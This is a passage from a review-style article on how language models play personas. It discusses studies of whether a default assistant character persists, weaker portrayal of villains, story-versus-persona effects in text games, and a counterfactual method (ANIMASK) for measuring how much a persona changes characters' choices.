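In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the Assistant persists when the model plays other characters. They studied Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The model answered emotional messages as itself or as one of four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. It also wrote stories about characters with strong emotions.

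Much of what was active in the Assistant was also active in the personas. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 per cent of responses for the Assistant and for every persona, including the dog. A feature for being Gemma, a language model made by Google, was active in 11 to 68 per cent of responses, depending on the persona. In stories, neither feature was active more than 2.2 per cent of the time.

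The personas differed from the Assistant in more than name. One feature that Danilov and colleagues associate with immersion was active in 8 per cent of the Assistant's responses, at least 90 per cent of each persona's, and all of the stories users requested. When they suppressed this feature and a related one, the model tended to write like an assistant trying to play a character.

This supports the idea that post-training affects how a model plays other people. But the comparison with stories is not quite fair, because each persona was answering an upset user and the stories had no such user. A kind English teacher would validate an upset user's feelings too. The personas were also very short, which left the model plenty of room to fall back on its usual manner.

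### Heroes, egoists and villains

If the default character is helpful and honest, selfish and dishonest characters should be harder to play. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad* with 800 characters from scenes in novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. The characters include moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables*, and villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*. The researchers gave each model a profile and a scene and told it to perform as an expert actor.

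A language model then listed the inconsistencies in each performance and gave each one from 1 to 5 penalty points. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total penalty, Dₘ is the largest single penalty, and T is the number of times the character spoke. A character who spoke six times and had one lapse worth 4 points would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5. These are the averages, along with those for seven models that can work with or without a stage of written reasoning:

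| Moral level | All models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragon | 3.21 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| Egoist | 2.71 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Villain | 2.62 | 2.59 | 2.57 |

Most of the drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are not truly wicked. This fits a helpful default character better than one that merely avoids causing harm. However, the gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains is modest. For characters who speak equally often, it equals about one extra penalty point, or a single minor lapse, per performance.

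When the models played villains badly, they often made them crude. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen named Maeve tries to talk her way into a paranoid king's tower. GLM-4.6, which scored highest at playing villains (2.96), wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 with written reasoning, which scored 2.53, had the two characters shout insults and threats at each other. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

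As further evidence that safety training is to blame, Yi and colleagues note that characters with negative traits such as deceitfulness lost the most points. Their figures don't fit this explanation neatly, since loyal paragons had an average penalty of 3.43, higher than the 3.33 for cruel villains.

Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote nearly 24,000 dilemmas for *RoleCDE*, covering about 8,000 characters. Most of the characters are ordinary people with jobs or hobbies, and the paper does not grade them by morality. In each dilemma, a value attributed to the role conflicts with an ethical one, such as profit with legality, and the model must choose between them and explain why. Of 17 models, 12 chose the role's value less than half the time. The share of such choices ranged from 13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59 per cent for GPT-4.1, and it hardly changed between easy and hard dilemmas.

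A low share does not always mean that the model dropped the character. One character, a trade compliance officer, must decide whether to report a minor problem and delay an urgent shipment, and reporting it is part of the officer's job. The researchers had GPT-4o derive each role's value so that it would oppose the ethical one, which gave some characters values they might well not hold. The study also has no record of what each model would choose with no role. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *ANIMASK* and conclude that the default limits how far a character will go.

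Fine-tuning two small models on similar dilemmas made them side with the role more often in every category of character, with only small changes in general ability. If models have a default character that limits their roles, training can evidently change it.

### Whether villains are simply harder

Weak villains have more ordinary explanations. A manipulator has to say one thing and want another, which is harder to write than plain kindness. Villains also make up only 2.6 per cent of the characters in the collection from which Yi and colleagues drew their test. And the judges are chat models themselves, so they may be poor at recognising a well-written villain.

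Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, controlled for some of this. They used a common template to write profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and kept length and detail similar in both groups. Nearly half the characters were newly invented, so a model could not rely on having read about them. Five models all played the immoral characters worse, by 6 to 9 points on a test that uses conversations among several characters. Whether a character was famous or invented made little consistent difference. Human raters found the same pattern.

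The scoring may explain part of the gap on the researchers' other test, which uses interviews. One of its five criteria is control of toxic language, so a villain can lose marks for a line that fits his character.

Jun and colleagues also rewrote characters to reverse their morals. With Qwen3-235B, making good characters bad lowered the score in the conversations by 22.2 points, but making bad characters good raised it by only 3.5. Rewriting probably does some damage itself, for example by making a profile less coherent. If that damage is the same in both directions and its effect and morality's are additive, the damage accounts for about 9 points and morality for about 13.

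The best evidence against the ordinary explanation comes from testing a model before and after preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Its fidelity to moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, while its fidelity to immoral characters fell from 13.4 to 7.0. The villains had not become harder to write, so the training must have widened the gap. The smaller gap that existed before training, which also appeared in the overall score, may be due to the difficulty of villains or to earlier training.

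### What each account predicts about switching

Suppose an agent has played a thief for twenty turns, and its prompt now tells it to play a king. On Shanahan and colleagues' account, the agent's behaviour depends only on the text in its context. The new persona makes the king's style of speech more likely, but the old lines still make the thief's more likely, so any mistakes should sound like the thief. Changing from king to thief should be about as hard as changing from thief to king. If the history is cleared, no trace of the thief should remain.

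If the model has a default character, many of its mistakes should sound like the Assistant, even with an empty history. Switching from a ghost to a tutor should also be easier than the reverse, and if the persona drops out of the prompt, the agent should revert to the Assistant rather than to its last role. If instead villains are merely difficult to write, an agent will play them badly at any point in the sequence, but its other characters should not suffer.

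The measurements by Lu and colleagues do not fit any of these predictions perfectly. Emotional conversations moved the models away from the Assistant even without a persona, so the models do not always return to their default character. The models were also sensitive to the latest message, which suggests that a role can weaken without a switch in the prompt, perhaps when a player asks the ghost for a checklist.

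## Does the persona or the story decide what the agent does?

An agent's prompt describes both a character and a situation, and both suggest how to behave. Most people would expect a support engineer to read error logs, whatever the engineer's personality. The persona p and the setting c are separate inputs in the policy formula, so researchers can change either one alone and compare the effects. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) did this with three text games in *The Story Shapes the Agent* and found that the story affected most actions far more than the persona did.

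### One investigation in three stories

In one game, a student on a tropical research island investigates a disease outbreak. In another, a support engineer tracks down a computer fault, and in the third, a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Each investigation has four stages in a fixed order. On the island, the agent must work out the category of disease, then the disease itself, how it spread and how to treat it. In the mansion, it must work out the category of crime, then the suspect, the location and the method.

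The agent chooses from a menu of four types of action: reading a document, talking to a character, testing something or moving between six locations. Testing means examining items on the island, running diagnostics on the computers and checking alibis in the mansion. Each stage has a turn limit, and the agent can use each source only once per stage. Between stages, the program clears the agent's context and carries over only its last answer.

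Wang and colleagues wrote ten personas based on theories of learning styles. One learner prefers conversation, for example, while another skims and trusts first impressions. Each persona has a description of about 80 words and a short reminder at each stage, and the description is the same in every game. The researchers ran each persona with Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, three times in each of seven scenarios per game:

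10 personas × 3 models × 3 games × 7 scenarios × 3 runs = 1,890 sessions

### What the story changed

These are GPT-4o's average shares of each type of action, as percentages. Moving makes up the rest.

| Story | Read | Talk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 24 | 29 | 6 |
| Computer fault | 58 | 6 | 7 |
| Theft | 39 | 18 | 19 |

The other two models also talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the theft game. To compare the story's influence with the persona's, Wang and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in each behaviour that each one accounts for:

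η² = SS(factor) / SS(total)

SS is a sum of squared differences from the overall average. SS(total) includes every difference, while SS(factor) includes only those of group averages, such as the average amount of reading in each story. For reading, talking and testing, η² was 5 to 31 times as large for the story as for the persona. The gap was smaller for moving, and for Llama the persona's η² was slightly larger than the story's (0.25 against 0.21).

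The disease game has seven characters and the computer game has five, with 12 documents in each, but this difference is too small to explain the results. If an agent talked to every character once and read every document once, talking would make up 37 per cent of those actions in the disease game and 29 per cent in the computer game. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 55 and 9 per cent.

Wang and colleagues call these habits narrative priors and suggest that models learn them from training text, where medicine is associated with consultation and computing with documentation. They argue that, because the habits often fail to help, they are not sensible adaptations to each game. The evidence for this is mixed. Reading more was correlated with success in the computer game for all three models, so the documents may have been useful. Talking more in the disease game was correlated with success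 for Llama and failure for GPT-4o. Of the nine correlations between a story's typical action and success, four were significantly positive and three significantly negative.

The researchers also predicted that agents would talk more in a new game about a kitchen inspector than they had on average in the first three games, because writing about kitchens often describes teamwork. GPT-4o did talk more. Talk made up 21.3 per cent of its actions, compared with an average of 17.7 per cent in the earlier games. But the prediction was easy to meet, because the computer game had lowered the average so much that even the theft game was above it.

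### A classifier that found sociable learners everywhere

Within a single story, the persona still mattered a lot. In the computer game, it accounted for up to 64 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Some personas never solved a game that others always solved. A classifier trained and tested on the same story correctly identified which of the ten personas was in use 31.9 per cent of the time, and it identified the sociable learner in 90.5 per cent of computer-game sessions.

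When the researchers trained the classifier on one story and tested it on another, its accuracy fell to 10.4 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. In four of the six pairings of stories, it labelled between 71 and 97 per cent of the sessions as the sociable learner. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 10 per cent however the agents behave, so the low accuracy may not mean that a persona's behaviour is unrecognisable in a new story.

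A classifier might well do this when the averages differ so much between stories. An agent that spends a quarter of its actions talking is exceptionally sociable in the computer game but ordinary in the disease game. A fairer test would compare each agent with others in the same story.

Accuracy across stories doubled to 21.0 per cent when only the five most consistent personas were included, but this apparent improvement has the same problem. The sociable learner was among those five for every model, so labelling every session as sociable would have scored 20 per cent.

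### Measuring consistency

The researchers' other measure does allow for the shift. They describe each session by 16 numbers, including the share of each action, how many locations the agent visited and how often it returned to one. They average each number for a persona in a story, and then compare it with the other personas in that story:

z = (b − μ) / σ

b is the persona's average, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across all ten personas. For example, if agents in the disease game spend an average of 30 per cent of their actions talking, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the sociable learner spends 35 per cent, its z is 1. If the average in the computer game is 6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the sociable learner would have the same z at 8 per cent.

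Each persona then has a profile of 16 z-scores for each story. The Behavioral Consistency Index is the average correlation between these profiles over the three pairs of stories:

C = [corr(z₁, z₂) + corr(z₁, z₃) + corr(z₂, z₃)] / 3

An index of 1 means that the persona differs from the others in the same pattern in every story, and an index near 0 means that its pattern in one story is little help in predicting its pattern in the next. The sociable learner had the highest average, at 0.44, but its scores were 0.80 with Llama, 0.29 with GPT-OSS and 0.22 with GPT-4o. The confident learner scored 0.73 with Llama and −0.15 with GPT-OSS. A persona that has a consistent effect across stories with one model may therefore not have one with another.

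Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels 1,000 times to find out what chance alone could produce, and 5 per cent of the results were above 0.33. Several of Llama's personas scored above 0.33, but none of GPT-4o's did, and the researchers ran their follow-up experiments on GPT-4o.

### Words that name an action

Wang and colleagues explain consistency by what they call behavioural anchors, parts of a description that correspond directly to an available action. For example, "prefers conversation" corresponds to the talk action, but "high-level thinking" doesn't correspond to any available action.

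In the analysis, however, they count anchors from the agent's behaviour, not from the words. One of the 16 features is an anchor if its z-score is more than 0.3 from zero, with the same sign, in all three stories. The number of anchors accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in the index. This is nearly true by definition, because a profile that deviates in the same direction in every story will usually correlate well between stories.

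The number of action words in a persona's description did not significantly predict how well the classifier recognised that persona in a new story, though a test with ten personas could easily miss a moderate effect. The skimming learner's description has no action words, yet that persona ranked second for consistency. The description of the learner who wants to cover every source has four action words, but that persona ranked ninth, perhaps because those words point to every kind of action at once.

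### Taking out "conversation"

A more direct test is to change the words. The sociable persona begins "Strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". Wang and colleagues replaced this with "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", rewrote the rest in the same style, and ran 63 sessions with each version. These are the correlations between stories:

| Stories compared | Original | Rewritten |
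|---|---|---|
| Disease and computer fault | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Disease and theft | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Computer fault and theft | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Average (the index) | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The index fell by 95 per cent, but this is not decisive because most of the fall comes from one pair of stories. The persona also had little measurable consistency to begin with, since the original 0.22 was already within the range that shuffled labels produce.

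The effect on talking, considered alone, is more convincing. The z-scores for talking in the three stories were 0.31, 0.88 and 0.72 with the original persona, and 0.12, 0.34 and 0.15 with the rewritten one. With the rewritten persona, the agent still talked more than average in every story, but by a much smaller margin.

Besides removing action words, the rewrite turned plain English into academic jargon and changed the reminder at each stage, which had told the agent to start with conversations. Testing a plain-English persona that also names no action on the menu, such as one who "enjoys company and trusts other people's judgement", would help show whether the agent needed the word "conversation" or just a description that was easy to understand.

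The researchers repeated the experiment with the learner who covers every source, and the index fell from 0.86 to 0.37. The 0.86 is puzzling because their main results give the same persona an index of about zero with GPT-4o. Even the rewritten version's 0.37 is higher than the index of any of GPT-4o's ten personas in the main experiment. Until someone explains the difference, this result adds little support.

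### Orders and code names

If a persona is too vague to have the same effect in different stories, an order might work better. Wang and colleagues replaced the persona with an instruction to spend at least 60 per cent of actions on one type of action, either reading, talking or testing. The requested action became more common in eight of the nine combinations of order and story. But under the same order, its share of all actions still differed between stories by 17 to 27 percentage points, compared with 13 to 33 without orders.

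The exception was the order to test in the theft game, which had no effect. The researchers say the story had already made the agent test as much as it could, yet without the order GPT-4o tested in only 19 per cent of its moves in that game. The rule against using a source twice may have left it with too few alibis to check.

A further experiment replaced the action verbs with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA", in case the verbs were triggering the habits. In the disease game, talking rose from 31 to 52 per cent of actions, and reading fell from 29 to 4 per cent. Reading in the computer game stayed at about 59 per cent. Testing in the theft game rose from 18 to 32 per cent, but with only seven sessions per game this could be chance. The habits evidently do not depend on the verbs, but they may depend on other words in the menu if it still named the person or document behind each code.

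### What the ratio depends on

The claim that the story matters 5 to 31 times as much as the persona applies to the stories and personas the researchers chose, not to language models in general. GPT-4o's shares of reading in the three stories were 24, 58 and 39 per cent, a variance of about 194. Without the computer game (58 per cent), the variance would be about 56. If the personas' effect stayed the same, a ratio of 10 would then fall to about 3.

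More varied personas would reduce it too. The ten learners differ in how they like to gather information, but they have no motivations of their own, and all want to solve the case. A detective and the thief's accomplice would presumably behave very differently in the same mansion. The story also gives the agent a job, which is part of a character, so when an engineer who "prefers conversation" reads logs all day, one part of the character's description has outweighed another. Wang and colleagues report no games without a persona for comparison.

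*Stable Personas* (2026) got the opposite result, though it varied and measured different things. The assigned persona accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in questionnaire answers and in observers' ratings of conversations, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 1 per cent. Personas also show clearly in writing. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier choosing among 43 personas correctly identified the writer of 32.6 per cent of posts and comments, against 2.3 per cent by chance. Wang and colleagues analysed only actions, so their sociable engineer may have used sociable language while reading the logs.

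Their models are also older than today's, and the size of such effects may change. Some of the largest effects come from early models playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reconstructed the figures from an earlier study's charts. With the same payoffs, GPT-4 never cooperated when the game was described as a business meeting, but cooperated 98.7 per cent of the time when it was described as a conversation between friends. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports smaller shifts from a milder change. When the payoffs were stated in numbers, 14 models chose the self-interested option 7.7 percentage points more often in two such games, and the option best for everyone 10.6 percentage points less often.

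### People change with the situation too

An agent can stay in character even when the situation strongly affects what it does, because people also behave differently in different situations. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, estimated the personality, values and motives expressed in three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 people. About 73 per cent of the variation was between posts by the same person. Some of this is probably measurement error, since their two scoring methods hardly agreed on individual traits (the average correlation was 0.06). Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, criticise simulated people with fixed personas for behaving almost the same in every situation, far more consistently than real people do.

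Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave agents the same trait descriptions in four kinds of conversation. Agreeable agents reached agreement in 90 per cent of discussions about which artworks to save from a fire, and disagreeable agents in 70 per cent. In disputes over a refund, agreeable agents reached agreement 20 per cent of the time and disagreeable agents never did. The setting mattered more than the trait, but agreeable agents were more accommodating in both settings. Extraverts reached agreement more often than introverts over the artworks and less often over the refund. Judging by the percentages, each group had only about ten conversations in each setting.

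The consistency index is therefore more useful to a designer than the ratio, because a sociable engineer should talk more than other engineers but need not talk as much as a sociable doctor. By that standard, GPT-4o's sociable learner stayed partly in character, since it talked more than the average learner in all three stories.

### A questionnaire for a war game

If a persona affects actions only when something connects it to the available choices, a designer could supply the connection. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, tried this with PERIL, a game of world conquest based on Risk. Before the game starts, the language model sets weights for rules such as "attack if you have at least twice the enemy's units". A program then makes every move, scoring the possible moves by these rules and picking one at random,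 with higher-scoring moves more likely.

The researchers compared two ways of turning a persona into weights. In the direct method, the model reads the persona and the rules and gives each rule a weight from 0 to 100, with 5 as the default. In the other, it answers a questionnaire in character, without knowing how the answers will affect the rules. One statement is "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." Agreeing adds points to rules that favour weak opponents and quiet borders, and subtracts them from the opposite rules. If r is a rule's points as a share of the maximum, and is positive, the weight is

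w = 5 + 0.5 × 95r

A rule with half the possible points gets a weight of 28.75, almost six times the default. Disagreement changes the weight much less. The formula printed for negative scores gives a weight of 4.9 to a rule that the persona rejects completely.

Licato and colleagues picked 50 varied personas from a sample of 175,000 and ran tournaments of 1,225 two-player games. Another model had rated how strategic each persona sounded. When GPT-4o used the questionnaire, these ratings correlated with success at 0.49 and 0.40 in two tournaments. With direct weights, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.05. In one questionnaire tournament, a geopolitical strategist came first and a young child laughing at a street performer came last, but a person with a fear of throwing things away came fifth. The pattern was less reliable with the small Llama 3 model.

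They conclude that asking a model to act as a persona may not be enough to change its decisions, which broadly agrees with Wang and colleagues. The direct weights did have some effect, though, because the players' rankings were more alike between the two direct tournaments (a correlation of 0.52) than between the two questionnaire ones (0.28). The direct weights made some players reliably better than others, but these weren't the players whose personas sounded strategic.

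The questionnaire also supplies much of the link between traits and actions. Like PANDA's classifier, it is separate from the model that plays the character, and its statements are already close to game choices.

### A chair who fears being blamed

A more recent experiment suggests that a model can do some of this translation unaided. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department whose seven members discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The chair made the final decision. The medical evidence was worded identically in every run, and only the prompts for the chair and the deputy changed.

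Each persona had two versions. The first gave rules of conduct, such as ruling quickly and dismissing objections. The second described only traits and motives, and could not include "surgery", "test", "delay", "family" or certain other words for the chair's options. In the second version, the autocratic chair's self-esteem depends on being right, and the avoidant chair worries about who will be held responsible if things go wrong. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the chair decided to operate immediately. Without a persona, the chair did so in 57 per cent of runs.

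| Chair | Rules of conduct | Traits and motives only |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | 93 | 77.5 |
| Avoidant | 2 | 15 |

The traits alone produced 57 per cent of the rules' effect for the autocratic chair and 76 per cent for the avoidant one. The avoidant chair also ordered more tests, although its persona did not mention tests. Evidently, a persona can change how often the agent chooses an action without naming that action.

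Other behaviours appeared rarely or never unless the rules specified them. The avoidant chair involved the family in the decision in 78 per cent of runs with rules but 7.5 per cent with traits, even though its traits included a liking for spreading responsibility. The autocratic chair often dropped its backup plan with rules but never with traits alone. Bai and colleagues point out that the missing behaviours would break norms of good medical practice, and suggest that the model's safety training may suppress them, which would fit the default-character view. The behaviours may also be harder to infer from the traits, since a nervous chair can share the blame in many ways without involving the family.

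Unlike the learning styles, these personas include motives. From a character's fear of blame, for example, the model can infer that the character would order another test. But every case took place in the same department, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same chair would be as hesitant in a mansion or on a battlefield.

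## How much of a character's choice comes from the persona?

In the hospital experiment, the runs without a persona gave a baseline for judging what each persona added. This baseline was easy to get because every run contained the same decision. In a story, each decision comes up only once, after events the characters have caused, so researchers need a new baseline for each decision.

*Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave models information from a novel up to a turning point and asked which of four options the character chose. The test used 1,462 decisions from 388 novels. GPT-4 was right 62.9 per cent of the time, or 68.0 per cent with a better method of finding relevant passages, while human readers were right 92.0 per cent of the time. Adding the character's motivation raised GPT-4's accuracy above 95 per cent, but some motivations gave away the answer. For example,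 Jean Valjean must decide whether to let an innocent man take his punishment, and the motivation supplied for him includes his decision to turn himself in.

A right answer also doesn't show that the model needed to know anything about Valjean, because a chat model with no persona might well choose to confess too. To address this problem, in September 2026 Zhang and colleagues removed the persona at each decision and had the model choose again.

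### Freezing a story part-way

The ANIMASK system turns a book or script into a simulated world. A language model picks a point roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the way through the text and builds the characters and their situation from everything before it. The characters never see the rest, which the researchers keep as a record of what the human author wrote next.

The researchers used 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese short-drama scripts. They checked that none of the models could identify the texts, continue them word for word or otherwise show signs of having memorised them.

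The personas are much longer than LIGHT's. In one story, a town has pumped its lake dry, and Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter, has discovered that a woman named Yola can make a cup pour endless water by touching it. Sela's persona covers how she speaks, what she values, whom she knows, what she remembers and what she cannot do, such as read fluently. It also describes how she reacts to certain situations, such as treating failure as a reason to try something else. Her long-term motivation, to understand the cups and restore the town's water, never changes, but the model can rewrite her current goal after each round of the story.

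In each replay, one model plays all the main characters. The researchers ran every story with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus, for a total of 240 replays. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sets the scenes, works out the consequences of actions and plays the minor characters, but nothing in the system directs the plot. A replay ends when the central conflict or every character's goal is settled, when two rounds in a row bring no real change, or when it reaches its round limit, which is at most 40.

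### Making each choice twice

A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads each finished replay and lists the choices that matter, such as whether to steal something, forgive someone or abandon a plan. The researchers then rebuild the prompt for that moment, replace the persona with the sentence "You are a character in this story", and run the model again. The character keeps its name, location, factual memories and everything that has happened in the replay, but loses its traits, relationships and motivation. In the notation of the policy formula, the comparison is between

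π(a | p, m, c, h) and π(a | c, h)

It therefore measures the effect of persona and motivation together and cannot separate them.

The judge labels both actions by how hard the character pushes, without knowing which action came from which prompt. These are the labels, from weakest to strongest:

| Label | What the character does |
|---|---|
| Yield | Gives way, drops a plan or complies under pressure |
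| Hold | Waits, watches or avoids acting |
| Press | Pursues a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating |
| Oppose | Openly refuses, accuses or makes a demand |
| Cross | Uses force, threats, theft or deception, or breaks a rule |

Only the manner of the action counts, so a lie told for a good cause is still "cross".

The judge also reads the persona and the situation with the real action hidden, and names the label that the persona calls for. It can add one neighbouring label if the persona clearly supports that too. Together these form the set of actions the persona supports, I. If y is the label of what the character did and y⁰ is the label of what the model did without the persona, then

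adherence = Pr(y ∈ I)

efficacy = Pr(y ∈ I and y⁰ ≠ y)

Adherence is how often the character did something its persona supports. Efficacy is how often it did so and the model without the persona did something with a different label. Here are three invented decisions:

| Decision | Persona supports | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatty cook finds food missing | Press | Asks the stable boys about it (press) | Asks the guards about it (press) |
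| A guard tells a proud knight to give up his sword | Oppose | Refuses (oppose) | Hands it over (yield) |
| A greedy thief is alone with an open strongbox | Cross | Waits by the door (hold) | Waits by the door (hold) |

The cook and the knight act in line with their personas, so adherence is two thirds. Only the knight's persona changed the label, so efficacy is one third. The model would have pressed even without the cook's persona. The thief acts out of character, doing what the model does by default.

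One of the real decisions resembles the knight's. Caspar Wick and Nell Sorrel have finished a job at the manor of Lady Isolde Varne, who won't pay them or let them leave. She orders them into separate rooms. Caspar's persona calls for opposing her, and he refuses to leave Nell. Without the persona, he walks towards his room as told while looking for exits. The judge labelled this "press", although the rules classify complying under pressure as "yield". Both labels differ from "oppose", so the decision counts towards efficacy either way, but the labels are evidently open to argument.

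### What the persona changed

The replays yielded 3,846 decisions. Zhang and colleagues analysed 2,824 of them, leaving out characters who had done badly in interviews about who they were. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Adherence | Fits without persona | Efficacy | Persona prevails when default doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 74 | 17 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83 | 73 | 16 | 59 |
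| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83 | 81 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86 | 74 | 18 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80 | 72 | 16 | 54 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84 | 74 | 16 | 60 |

Even without the persona in its prompt, the model made a choice that the persona supports in about three out of four decisions. Adherence alone therefore overstates how much the persona influenced the characters' choices.

The difference between the first two columns is perhaps the simplest measure of the persona's effect. Adding the persona raised the share of fitting actions by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by only 2 for Gemini. These gains are smaller than the efficacy figures because some actions stopped fitting the persona when it was added. This happened in about 5 per cent of GPT-5.5's decisions.

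Each model's decisions come from its own replays. In Gemini's replays, characters faced situations that called for crossing a line 25 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent in GPT-5.5's, so Gemini may not be worse at playing characters than the others.

### Is the model too cautious?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who the character is, while the model determines how far the character will go. They base this partly on what happened at each level of force. The table combines all six models:

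| Persona calls for | Share of decisions (%) | Done with persona (%) | Done without persona (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5 | 67 | 59 |
| Hold | 6.8 | 69 | 66 |
| Press | 52.9 | 86 | 80 |
| Oppose | 18.3 | 85 | 70 |
| Cross | 17.5 | 80 | 66 |

Characters did something weaker than their persona called for 20 per cent of the time when the label was "cross" (crossing a line), 8 per cent when it was "oppose", and 3 per cent or less for the other labels. Some of this pattern is built into the scale, because "cross" is the strongest label and any departure from it has to be weaker, just as any departure from "yield" has to be stronger. The rest may reflect a limit on forceful behaviour.

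Characters also missed calls to yield or hold more often than calls to cross. This fits a preference for the middle of the scale at least as well as it fits timidity, which should have made yielding and holding easy. Under such a preference, the model tends toward ordinary persistence whether the persona calls for surrender or violence. The default was weaker than the persona's call at one decision in six and stronger at one in ten, perhaps partly because far more personas called for the top two labels than for the bottom two.

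Some evidence still supports a limit. GPT-5.5's characters kept only 64 per cent of calls to cross, against 79 to 87 per cent for the other models. Outside these story worlds, Yi and colleagues found that models play egoists and villains worse than good characters, and the Assistant Axis offers a possible mechanism. But the persona made its largest difference at "oppose" and "cross", raising the share of matching actions by about 15 points. A written description can evidently make a model more forceful, though not always as forceful as the character.

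### How much the comparison misses

Efficacy probably understates the persona's influence, because removing the persona does not remove its effects on the story so far. Suppose a stubborn servant has refused the king's orders for ten rounds before the persona is removed. The model can still read those refusals and continue them, so the judge would give the same label with and without the persona, even though the servant only began refusing because of it. This may also be why the models crossed a line so often without a persona, since the character may already have begun a theft or a lie because of it.

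Some of the character's memories may also contain information about the persona. One of Sela's memories is that she wants to understand Yola "more than anything". If this counted as a factual memory and was left in after the removal, it still gave the model a fair indication of her motivation.

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat efficacy as a lower bound on how often the persona changed the action, and adherence as an upper bound:

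efficacy ≤ share of actions the persona changed ≤ adherence

For GPT-5.5, the true share of choices on which the persona changes the outcome would lie between 17 and 86 per cent. The paper's statement that the share is less than one in five fits only the bottom of that range.

Even the lower bound assumes that the model will produce the same label again whenever the persona makes no difference, which is not quite true. The models choose their words partly at random, so a character might refuse an order on one run and negotiate on the next with the same prompt. The researchers argue that broad labels absorb this variation. Repeating some of the choices with the persona still in place would show how much remains, but they report no such control.

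Broad labels also hide differences. "Press" covers asking, travelling, proposing, cooperating, confessing and negotiating. It fit the persona at 53 per cent of decisions, so a character who always pressed would match the persona that often. Sela might press by questioning Yola gently or by following her through the market for nine days, and both would get the same label. The labels also miss the choice between reading and talking, which varied greatly between stories in Wang and colleagues' experiments. ANIMASK measures how far a persona changes the force of an action, but not the many other changes a persona can make.

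The judge adds uncertainty of its own. Three of the paper's authors labelled samples of the data by hand and compared their labels with the judge's, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed with the human majority at 0.54 on what the persona called for and at 0.71 on what the character did. The humans agreed with each other at only 0.51 on both, so the judge did about as well as one could ask, on a task that people find hard. Efficacy came out at 0.18 with the human labels and 0.25 with the judge's on the same decisions. (The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so neither number applies to the whole study.)

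Checks like this are needed because model judges can misread characters. *PersonaEval* (2025) found that leading models were worse than people at telling from a dialogue which character was speaking.

### Goals that characters keep and seldom reach

In one of the scripts, a man offers a secretary a deal that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts, and two years later they are engaged. In the replays, under all six models, the story ends without her accepting or refusing.

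Most of the replays finished in a similar way:

| How the replay ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Standstill | 118 |
| Out of rounds or time, with the story still moving | 102 |
| Other resolution, such as a goal failing | 13 |
| A goal achieved | 7 |

By contrast, 39 of the 40 originals resolved their central tension. Comparing this with 7 of 240 exaggerates the gap, because the two figures come from different measures. The judge also scored both versions from 1 to 7 for how close the central tension was to being settled, and the gap is still large on this scale. Of the 40 originals, 39 finished at 6 or 7, compared with 44 of the 240 replays (18 per cent).

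The motivations were still in the prompt, and the characters kept restating them but avoided doing anything irreversible. The terminator, the model that decides when a replay is over, does not count restating or renegotiating terms as real change, so two characters who spend two rounds refining an offer can stall the story.

The researchers chose stories in which characters have conflicting goals, so the characters could never all succeed. But if characters failed only because others succeeded, many replays should have ended with somebody losing, and very few did. The agents in LIGHT-Quests achieved their act goals 42 per cent of the time, although those goals needed only one action and the agents had been trained with rewards for reaching them. The model playing Sela gets no reward for restoring the water, so it has to infer from the text that a person who wants something this badly would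 at some point take a risk to get it.

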